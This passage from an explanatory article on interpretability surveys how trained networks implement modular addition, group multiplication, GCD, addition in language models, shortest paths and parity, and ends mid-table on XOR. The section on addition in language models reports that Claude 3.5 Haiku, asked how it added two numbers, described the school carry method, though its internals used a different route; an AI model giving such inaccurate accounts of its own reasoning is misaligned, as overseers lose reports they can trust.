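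They proved that a few frequencies are enough. If the network chooses m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other answer by more than δ·m, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With a margin of δ = 0.1 and a probability of 0.9, five frequencies are enough for p = 59 and nine for p = 5,900. The required number grows with the logarithm of p, as does the largest number of factors that a whole number can have.

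The experiments covered transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and plain layered networks, each with one to four hidden layers. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. The inputs to first-layer neurons were close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, and replacing them with exact waves mostly left accuracy unchanged. When p was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem more directly than the other results do.

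However, the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that matched no factor, and McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. The theorem about random frequencies doesn't use the factors of p either. "Adding up evidence from a few waves" would describe most of the findings just as well, without mentioning remainders. The account also doesn't cover plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors, which learn about p/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of p. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or trainable vectors reduces the number.

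### Does the Clock occur in practice?

In a follow-up by much of the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza networks have nearly the same internal geometry. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs formed over all pairs of numbers. The Clock algorithm puts each pair's sum on the edge of a circle, while averaging spreads the midpoints over a disc.

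Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in both kinds of network, including the trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. A network that received the two vectors side by side, rather than summed, kept both points separate. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

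Their theorem partly assumes this conclusion, because it takes each neuron's input to be a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes products. These sums fit real networks well, which supports the assumption. But if the published Clock network used only the average of the two points, changing a and changing b would affect its scores equally. Zhong and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.33 between the two effects. One possible explanation is that changing a number's vector also changes the attention weights, which could make the effects unequal without changing the disc much.

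### The same algorithm, at which level?

Much of this disagreement depends on how closely one looks:

| Level of description | Example | Do the Clock and the Pizza match? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | the answer for each pair of numbers | yes |
| Overall scheme | several waves, with their scores added up | yes |
| Combining the two numbers | multiplying coordinates or averaging points | no, though real networks may nearly always average |
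| Weights | the particular frequencies and neurons | no, and two Pizza networks can differ as well |

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich's view that whether two algorithms are the same depends on one's purpose fits this case well. The overall scheme is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p, but you need to know whether the network averages to predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged, because only averaging makes opposite pairs difficult.

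The overall scheme is abstract but testable, since it would not fit a network that memorised a table of answers or one that added two ordinary numbers and subtracted p. However, evidence for the scheme can't establish that a network uses the Clock in particular.

### Composing shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a wider family of tasks called group multiplication, in which the network has to output the single action that equals two actions performed in a row. For example, turning a dial by a steps and then by b steps equals one turn by a + b steps. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and the order in which two shuffles are performed matters. Swapping the first two cards and then reversing the pack gives a different result from reversing the pack and then swapping the first two cards.

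Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks solve such tasks with representation theory, which replaces each action with a matrix so that performing two actions corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices of a and b by the inverse of the matrix of each candidate c, then scores c by the trace of the result (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal). On a dial, the matrix of a is a rotation by w·a. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's. The Clock would be a special case of one general algorithm.

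In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. Their networks track where individual cards go. For example, a pair of neurons might detect whether two shuffles together move the first card to the last place. If the first shuffle moves that card to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to the last place, then the first card ends up last exactly when m = n.

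To check whether places m and n match, two neurons assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtract the value of n from the value of m. The difference is zero only if the places match. One neuron applies ReLU to the difference and the other applies ReLU to its negative, so both output zero only on a match. The 25 combinations of a card and a final place together identify the shuffle. The shuffles that put a given card in a given place form a coset, and the networks also used other kinds of cosets.

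The researchers tested this account on 128 networks trained on five cards:

- Removing the neurons that showed no coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 networks.
- Flipping the signs of both shuffles' values changed nothing, while flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. The coset account predicts both results, because only a flip on one side stops matching values from cancelling.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. This makes sense if the neurons test for zero, because a single neuron can then detect mismatches in both directions. The matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

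Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-number representation that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. A network that counts the cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate produces scores that correlate with the traces, without computing any matrices. Most of the observations used to support the matrix theory fit both theories equally well.

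Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account was partly right about the structure. Each neuron belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, but within that representation the actions only rearrange a small set of vectors. For shuffles of five cards, one such set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron works with a pair of vectors from a set, so the network can use the representation's structure without multiplying matrices.

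They tested the combined account by using it to prove minimum levels of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, the method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence for the combined account in those networks, but the other networks may contain structure it misses, since their guarantees were weaker.

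A mathematical result supports the part about representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that in an idealised form of gradient descent, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, whatever the group. On a dial, this means a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the process as a lottery in which each frequency's random starting strength and alignment decide which one wins.

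The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary networks multiply, because it applies to networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Squaring x + y produces the term 2xy, so the activation function itself provides multiplication.

### Greatest common divisors without Euclid

The textbook method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is Euclid's algorithm, usually in the version that uses division. For example, dividing 160 by 120 leaves a remainder of 40, which divides 120 exactly, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40.

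In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of random numbers up to a million. He gave them the numbers as digits, in various bases, so unlike the modular addition networks, they had columns to work with. In base 10, the transformer was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but this is weak evidence that it had nearly learned Euclid's algorithm, because about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1. When Charton tested each GCD from 1 to 100 equally often, the transformer got only 13 of them right.

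Its mistakes were extremely regular. Nearly all pairs with the same GCD received the same answer, and that answer depended on the base:

| True GCD | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 |

The transformer seems to have learned a list of divisors that it can recognise from a number's last few digits, and to output the largest one on the list that divides both numbers. In base 2, it only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100, which share two final zeros, so the answer is 2² = 4. The numbers 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, which share none, so it outputs 1 instead of 7. In base 10, the last digits show divisibility by 2, 5 and some of their powers and products, but not by 3 or 7.

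This explains why the choice of base mattered far more than the size of the network. Base 31 is prime. Transformers trained in it recognised only the GCDs 1 and 31, and their accuracy stayed at about 61% at every size Charton tried. With base 420, which has many small factors, a transformer got 38 of the first 100 GCDs right.

With longer training or better-chosen examples, the transformers added further divisors to the list, usually small primes in increasing order. Charton compares this to a sieve, because each new prime splits every existing group of pairs into those it divides and those it doesn't. In his best experiments of this kind, the transformers got 91 of the first 100 GCDs right. Even a transformer that got 73 of the 100 right made predictable errors. It answered 1 when the GCD was any prime from 29 to 97, 7 when it was 49, and 27 when it was 81.

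The rules depended on the training data. When every GCD was equally common in training, the transformer still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for a whole group could change from one round of training to the next. In one case, it answered 1 for pairs with a GCD of 1, then mostly 19, then 73. It had apparently given small answers before only because they were the most common in their groups.

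Charton studied only inputs and outputs, which are usually weak evidence about which algorithm a network uses. In this case, the errors are much stronger evidence against Euclid's algorithm, because it works the same way in every base and has no special difficulty with 7. They are weaker evidence about how the transformers test divisibility internally.

These transformers use a divisibility test taught in school rather than Euclid's algorithm. Pupils check whether a number is divisible by 5 by looking at its last digit. They may also learn to test for 9 by adding up the digits and for 11 by alternately adding and subtracting them. In any base, the first of these sums tests for the number one below the base, and the second for the number one above it. In one experiment in base 30, the transformer unexpectedly learned 29 and 31, so it may have found those rules too.

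### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without training aimed at the task. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three fairly small models, released between 2021 and 2024, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

All three represent a number as a position on a line plus positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call the combined shape a helix. Take 37 + 25. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 37 is at 252°, the same place as 7, and 25 is at 180°, the same place as 5. The angles add to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. This gives the last digit, as the units column does in school. Adding the angles on the circle that repeats every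 100 numbers gives 62. Since 162 is at the same place on that circle, the position on the line is needed to tell the two apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the first number changed, then replaced the internal values for that number with the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original internal values and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size on some other tasks, namely dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models' representations of numbers probably contain other structure.

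Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They call this the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they only suppose it uses the trigonometric identities. The Pizza also starts with circles and ends with the angle of the sum, so their evidence supports the overall scheme more strongly than it supports the Clock.

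Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argued that language models have no general algorithm for arithmetic and rely on many simple heuristics. Individual neurons respond to patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern.

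Both accounts could describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 responds most strongly when the sum has certain last digits, so it looks like a rule of thumb when examined alone, even if the whole group of such neurons looks like a calculation with angles. The accounts still differ on whether a shared rule coordinates the neurons. If one does, a formula fitted to the neurons' responses to some sums should predict their responses to the rest. In GPT-J, formulas based on the helix preserved about 75% of the performance of the most important neurons, which suggests substantial coordination but leaves room for exceptions. All three models also did worse on larger numbers, which exact addition of angles would not explain.

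Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described parallel paths in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the total and another determines the last digit. The second path uses features that act like entries in a memorised table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Combining the two paths gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

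Like the helix, these paths separate the last digit from the overall size, but looking up an answer in a memorised table is different from adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. Different models may also use different methods. The helix of the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models they studied. All three read each number in these sums as a single symbol, while Gemma 2 reads each digit separately and so needs some way to combine the digits, perhaps one closer to the column addition taught in school.

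## What decides whether training finds a textbook algorithm?

Two groups of researchers trained neural networks to find shortest paths. One group's network carried out Bellman–Ford, a textbook algorithm from the 1950s. The other group found no sign of a textbook algorithm in their network and proposed that it used a method nobody had described.

### Bellman–Ford in a graph network

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and each edge can have a length. Bellman–Ford finds the distance from a chosen source to every other node. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. In each round, for every node, it adds each neighbour's current value to the length of the connecting edge. The node's new value is the smallest of these sums and its current value.

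An example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, with S as the source. Its edges are S–A (length 1), S–B (5), A–B (2) and B–C (1).

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

After k rounds, each value is the length of the shortest path that uses at most k edges. A shortest path in a graph with n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so n − 1 rounds are always enough.

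A graph neural network stores a vector at each node and updates it in every layer using the vectors of the node's neighbours. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a small ReLU network processes each neighbour's vector together with the edge length, the layer takes the minimum of the results, and another small network computes the node's new vector. A round of Bellman–Ford has the same structure, so the network only has to learn to add the edge length to the neighbour's distance. Researchers use the term "algorithmic alignment" for this match between a network's steps and an algorithm's steps.

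Nerem and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such a network has to implement Bellman–Ford. Their loss adds a penalty η for every weight that isn't zero. Suppose that the network has L layers, each small network inside it has m layers, and the task is to carry out K rounds, with K no larger than L. The training set must include certain small graphs, and M is the number of nodes in it that the source can reach. If the total loss is within ε of its minimum, and

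ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)),

then every output is within a fraction Mε of Bellman–Ford's answer, on graphs of any size.

The proof relies on counting weights. Implementing K rounds of Bellman–Ford in a network with L layers, whose small networks each have m layers, takes mL + mK + K weights, and no network with fewer can do well on the training graphs. When K, L and m are all two, that makes ten weights, or five per layer. In each layer, one weight multiplies the neighbour's value, one multiplies the edge length, and three carry the result forward. A network with so few weights can do little besides add and take minimums, and the training graphs then determine how large the weights have to be. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves a similar guarantee with only K + 1 training graphs, but only for networks that have exactly K layers and combine a single number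 from each neighbour.

The theorem doesn't establish that gradient descent will reach such a low loss. To test this, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sizes of the weights, because gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of non-zero weights. On graphs of up to 200 nodes, the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they ran each two-round network three times in a row to get six rounds, the error on 1,000-node graphs stayed at about 0.004 with the penalty but rose from 0.018 to 0.095 without it.

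### Ten connections out of 18,240

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) repeated this training and searched the network for a circuit. Their method scores each connection by estimating how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from a corrupted input. In the corrupted input, all edge lengths are zero and the source's starting value is swapped with that of the other nodes. The method then builds a circuit from complete input-to-output paths through the highest-scoring connections.

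The network had 18,240 connections, and the method picked out the ten that the theorem predicts. On their own, these ten had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing them raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit was easy to find because the penalty had already done most of the pruning, and ranking the connections by the size of their weights also worked.

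The network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten connections didn't work on their own until about pass 3,000. In between, the network did the same job with a larger circuit, which the penalty gradually shrank. An analyst examining it at pass 1,000 would have found Bellman–Ford much harder to recognise.

He and colleagues also trained a network on two tasks at once: distances, and which nodes the source can reach. The textbook method for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The network received a separate input for this and had enough layers to do it. It scored 100% on reachability, but it didn't run breadth-first search. The circuit for both tasks had 11 connections, and its reachability score was

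2.65 − 0.29 × (the network's internal value for the distance).

Unreachable nodes keep their very large starting distance, so they get a negative score. The rule should fail for a reachable node that is far enough away, but this didn't show up on the test graphs. The penalty favoured fewer weights, and once the network had computed distances, reusing them took fewer weights than building a second circuit.

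### A spectral method in a transformer

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths one node at a time. The input was a list of edges followed by a source and a target. The graphs had up to ten nodes, and every edge counted the same, so the shortest path was the one with the fewest edges. The transformer was right on 99.42% of test cases, all on new graphs. The researchers found no evidence that it built up distances round by round, as Bellman–Ford does. They proposed an algorithm they call Spectral Line Navigation:

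1. Make a new graph, the line graph, with a point for each edge of the original. Connect two points if their edges share a node.
2. Give each edge coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the line graph's connections (its normalised Laplacian). Edges with many short routes between them tend to get similar coordinates.
3. Measure the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target, and find the closest pair.
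4. Move along the current node's edge in that pair, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the path reaches the target.

Suppose we want to go from S to C in the four-node graph above, ignoring the lengths. The only two edges that don't share a node are S–A and B–C. With one coordinate per edge, S–A is at 0.71, S–B and A–B are both at 0, and B–C is at −0.71. The only edge at the target is B–C. From S, the algorithm can take S–A, which is 1.42 away from B–C, or S–B, which is 0.71 away, so it moves to B. From there it can take B–C, at distance 0. The path S–B–C is correct, but the closest edge in these coordinates isn't guaranteed to lie on a shortest path.

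Much of the evidence that the transformer works this way is correlational. Some attention heads in the second layer attended to edges at the current node, and others to edges at the target, as step 3 requires. After the first layer, distances between the transformer's edge vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances between the edges' spectral coordinates. But any encoding that places nearby edges close together would probably correlate with those coordinates, and Cohen and colleagues didn't alter the vectors to see whether the path changed as predicted.

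The researchers also ran the algorithm itself on the test set, and it was right 99.32% of the time. This shows that the algorithm works, but two methods with similar accuracy needn't make the same mistakes. One coordinate was enough for roughly 80% of graphs, and the researchers increased the number for the others, but they don't explain how the transformer would know how many to use.

Their best evidence is a prediction about how many dimensions the transformer's vectors need. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so the matrix in step 2 can have 45 rows, and they predicted that the vectors would need more than 45 dimensions. Transformers with 64 dimensions learned the task and those with 32 didn't. Those with 32 could learn it when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. These results support the algorithm, though any method that stores each edge in its own direction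 would need a similar width.

### How much alignment explains

The graph network had a minimum built into every layer, and each node received information only from its neighbours, so each layer could do one round of Bellman–Ford. The transformer had neither feature, but attention is well suited to comparing many pairs of edges at once, as Spectral Line Navigation requires. Depth may matter too. The transformer had only two layers, while a path through ten nodes can have nine edges. Cohen and colleagues point to earlier work in which six-layer transformers, trained to find paths through binary trees, learned a mechanism that repeats from layer to layer.

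However, the two experiments also differed in how the networks were trained. The graph network learned to output distances after exactly two rounds of Bellman–Ford, so its training answers were the algorithm's intermediate values. The transformer learned from complete paths on graphs whose edges had no lengths, without a penalty that favoured using few weights. A graph network trained on the transformer's task might also have learned something other than Bellman–Ford.

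Another experiment by He and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because one graph network learned seven tasks together. On test graphs, it scored 98% on breadth-first search but 36% on depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before backing up. A layer that updates all nodes at once suits breadth-first search much better than depth-first search. The tasks may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the result supports alignment as an explanation but doesn't isolate its effect.

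### Short programs and longer inputs

For transformers, the most developed account of alignment uses RASP, the small programming language that Tracr compiles into weights. RASP allows only operations that a transformer can perform. A program can score every position against every other, average information according to those scores, and apply a function at each position. For example, a program can find the most frequent symbol in the list a, b, a, c by averaging over all positions, which gives a share of 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. It then outputs the symbol with the largest share. The same program works on a list of any length.

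Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. The conjecture is useful because anyone can look for a short program before training a network. But even if it correctly predicts when networks will generalise to longer inputs, the networks might not implement those programs.

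Huang and colleagues looked for the programs directly, using the method that extracted the five-line sorting program. The first version of each program has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. It matches the network exactly if layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector, can be replaced with a fixed rescaling. Its length grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer network gave 56 lines and a four-layer network gave 16,201,616. Deleting the unnecessary lines reduced both programs to the same three lines.

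The training lengths, test lengths and 90% threshold for a match were the same as for sorting. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs:

| Tasks | Total | Generalised | Generalised and yielded a program | Failed to generalise but yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were copying a string with repeated symbols, binary addition and parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s). In the formal-language tasks, the network had to output which symbols could come next, for example in a string of nested brackets. Five of the networks trained on these tasks generalised but depended on the layer normalisation that the method removes, so they may contain short programs that the method can't express.

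Researchers had already proposed several of the extracted programs. For example, the program that copies a string without repeated symbols records which symbol comes before each position. It then finds the position that follows the symbol it has just written and copies the symbol there. Researchers who analyze language models call this mechanism an induction head.

The test itself partly explains why the networks that generalise are also the ones that yield programs. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and a network that fails beyond 50 may behave erratically on longer inputs, in ways no short program would reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this by requiring a match only up to 50 symbols for six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest ones. Three yielded programs and three still didn't. So some networks that fail on long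 inputs seem to lack a simple algorithm even where they are accurate, while others have one that works only at the lengths they trained on.

### The same task with different starting weights

The existence of a short program for a task doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn that program. Two networks trained to copy strings without repeated symbols both scored 100% on the training lengths. On the longest inputs, the one with two layers and one head per layer scored 99%, while the one with four layers and four heads scored 0%.

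Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had generalised, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training:

| Task | Generalised | Yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of symbols | 10 | 7 |
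| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

The counting program is simple. It adds one to the last number written and stops at the second number given, but nine of the ten networks still failed on longer inputs. None of these ten generalised on the interleaved strings, although a network with a different architecture had. The conjecture therefore seems better at predicting whether some transformer can learn to generalise on a task than whether a given one will.

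Even among networks that succeed, the seed can change the method. Nine networks that copied in reverse yielded four different programs.

### Simplicity and training data

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, training may still favour one. In the graph network, a penalty favoured solutions with few weights. Even without a penalty, training is more likely to find a solution if many slightly different settings of the weights work almost as well, because it can reach that solution in more ways.

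The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. Near the solution is a region of weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than some small amount. Halving that amount shrinks the region's volume by a factor of 2^λ, so a small λ means that the weights need little precision. In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions fit n examples equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller λ are roughly n raised to the difference between their λ values. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows these odds.

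Training data can also determine which solution a network learns. The gaps between numbers in the training lists determined how two attention heads divided the work of sorting, which the researchers discovered by trying many kinds of lists. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead tried to calculate in advance which changes to the data would produce a chosen solution.

Their main test used transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit every training example. The Nested rule checks the order, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the totals. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all. Most networks learned Equal-Count, but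 some learned Nested.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training string more weight would change λ for each rule. Two types of string stood out. Correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end should increase the precision Nested needs. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, where the closing count is ahead for most of the string, should do the same for Equal-Count. Both rules reject both types, so adding more of these strings gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

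They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and measured accuracy on the omitted strings, counting rejection as correct:

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | 50% |

The first change worked as planned. It raised λ for networks that used Nested, barely affected the others, and led all 100 new networks to learn Equal-Count. The second change also moved the results in the intended direction, but for a different reason. λ fell for both rules, and further for Nested, although it was expected to rise for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which is accurate for tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

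They also trained a small language model with three million weights, changing how much the words in certain repeated phrases counted in training. Their calculation had linked these phrases to induction heads. When the words counted for nothing, induction heads barely formed, and when they counted double or fourfold, the heads formed earlier.

A simple test can tell whether a network has learned Nested or Equal-Count, because the two give different answers on some strings. With algorithms like the Clock and the Pizza, which give the same answer to every sum, researchers trying to steer training toward one or the other would have to look inside each network to see whether they had succeeded.

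### A limit on what training can find

Gradient descent sometimes fails to learn a rule even when a small network could compute it and an efficient algorithm could infer it from examples. The standard example is parity over a hidden set of bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden set quickly. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 for the bits in the set and 0 for the others. Three labelled examples give three equations, in which 1 + 1 = 0:

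- Input 110, label 1: c₁ + c₂ = 1
- Input 011, label 1: c₂ + c₃ = 1
- Input 111, label 0: c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0 and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the hidden set contains the first and third bits. With d bits, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d.

The method needs exact labels because it adds them together. According to *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1). For ten labels that is 49.95%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

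Gradient descent, by contrast, relies on averages over many examples, which contain very little information about parity. If a guess at the hidden set has one bit wrong, its predictions match the labels exactly half the time, the same as if every bit were wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a learner restricted to averages can therefore do little better than try every possible set. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, which is manageable, but about 126 trillion ways to choose 25.

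Kearns made this precise in 1998 with statistical queries. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over all examples, to within a fixed tolerance, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that any statistical-query algorithm able to learn every parity function on d bits must either make exponentially many queries or use an exponentially small tolerance.

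This applies to gradient descent only if the gradients are inexact enough. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a method which receives approximate gradients is a statistical-query algorithm, since each gradient is an average. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how inexact they have to be. Let b be the number of fresh examples averaged in each step and ρ the precision of the gradient, with every entry limited to between −1 and 1:

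- If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², and the network's size and the number of steps grow only polynomially with d, gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries can't.
- If b is smaller than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

At a precision of 0.001, the second case covers batches of fewer than 125 examples. But the imitation requires a specially designed network, so this doesn't suggest that an ordinary network would learn parities.

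Kearns's result also leaves open whether any particular parity is hard. It shows that every statistical-query algorithm fails on some parity, possibly a different one for each algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that one kind of training fails on any fixed parity over enough bits, including the parity of the whole input. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

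- The network has one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons and random starting weights from a bell curve.
- The inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, with d at least 30.
- The loss is minus the average product of the network's output and the label, with labels of 1 and −1. A perfect network scores −1 and a useless one scores 0.
- Training takes T steps of size η. Each step uses the exact average gradient and adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, which is also the spread of the starting weights.
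- The hidden set has k bits, where k is at least 72 times the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)).

The final loss is then within e^(−k/18) of 0, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18).

The network is large enough for the task, because k + 1 neurons can compute the parity exactly. But training fails because the gradients are exponentially small almost everywhere, so the added noise moves the weights at random.

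The constants make the guarantee weak for inputs of ordinary length. For 1,000 neurons, 1,000 bits, 1,000 steps and σ = 0.01, the theorem applies only if the hidden set has at least 945 bits. But in practice, gradient methods fail at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, though Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained one on the parity of a whole string. The transformer got 94% right at the training lengths and 63% on the longest inputs.

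Showing the running parity after each relevant bit in the training examples can remove the obstacle. Each step then combines only two values, and a wrong step produces a visible error. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from these intermediate steps. Training then removes the steps a few at a time until the transformer gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the same approach and proves a lower bound for learning from the final answers alone with approximate gradients. For the parity of a whole string, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them.

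### Prediction and hindsight

The ten-weight circuit is the clearest case of using theory to predict which algorithm a network would learn. Nerem and colleagues derived the circuit in 2025, and He and colleagues found it in a trained network the following year. But the researchers chose the architecture, the penalty and the training graphs so that training would favor Bellman–Ford. An analyst who receives a finished network rarely has that much control or information.

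Under ordinary conditions, the predictions are less specific. The RASP conjecture can identify tasks on which some transformer will probably handle longer inputs, and the parity theorems can rule out certain kinds of training. Neither predicts which algorithm a particular network will learn. Wang and Murfet could predict which rule a change in the data would favour, but only after training networks that used each rule and measuring them.

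Alignment often explains a result only in hindsight. It is easy to see why Spectral Line Navigation suits attention now that it has been proposed, but no one had predicted it from the transformer's design. Alignment also did not predict the reachability shortcut, because the graph network's layers fit breadth-first search as well as they fit Bellman–Ford. The effect of the random seed is even harder to explain. No one could have used these theories to identify, from the starting weights, the one network in ten whose learned counting extended to longer inputs.

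## Can a wrong algorithm pass the tests?

An analyst who finds an algorithm that fits a trained network has usually tried only a few others. An untried algorithm might fit just as well, and so might the same algorithm with its variables assigned to different neurons. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. By analogy, the explanation of a network is identifiable if only one explanation can pass the tests.

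Two explanations at different levels of detail, such as the Clock and the more abstract scheme based on remainders, can both be correct. Explanations at the same level conflict when they disagree about which steps the network takes, or where it takes them.

### Many explanations for one small network

The function XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and is true if exactly one of them is 1. A ReLU network can compute it with two neurons in its first layer,

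h₁ = ReLU(2a − b + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2b − a + 1),

and the output |h₁ − h₂|/3, which takes two more neurons.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
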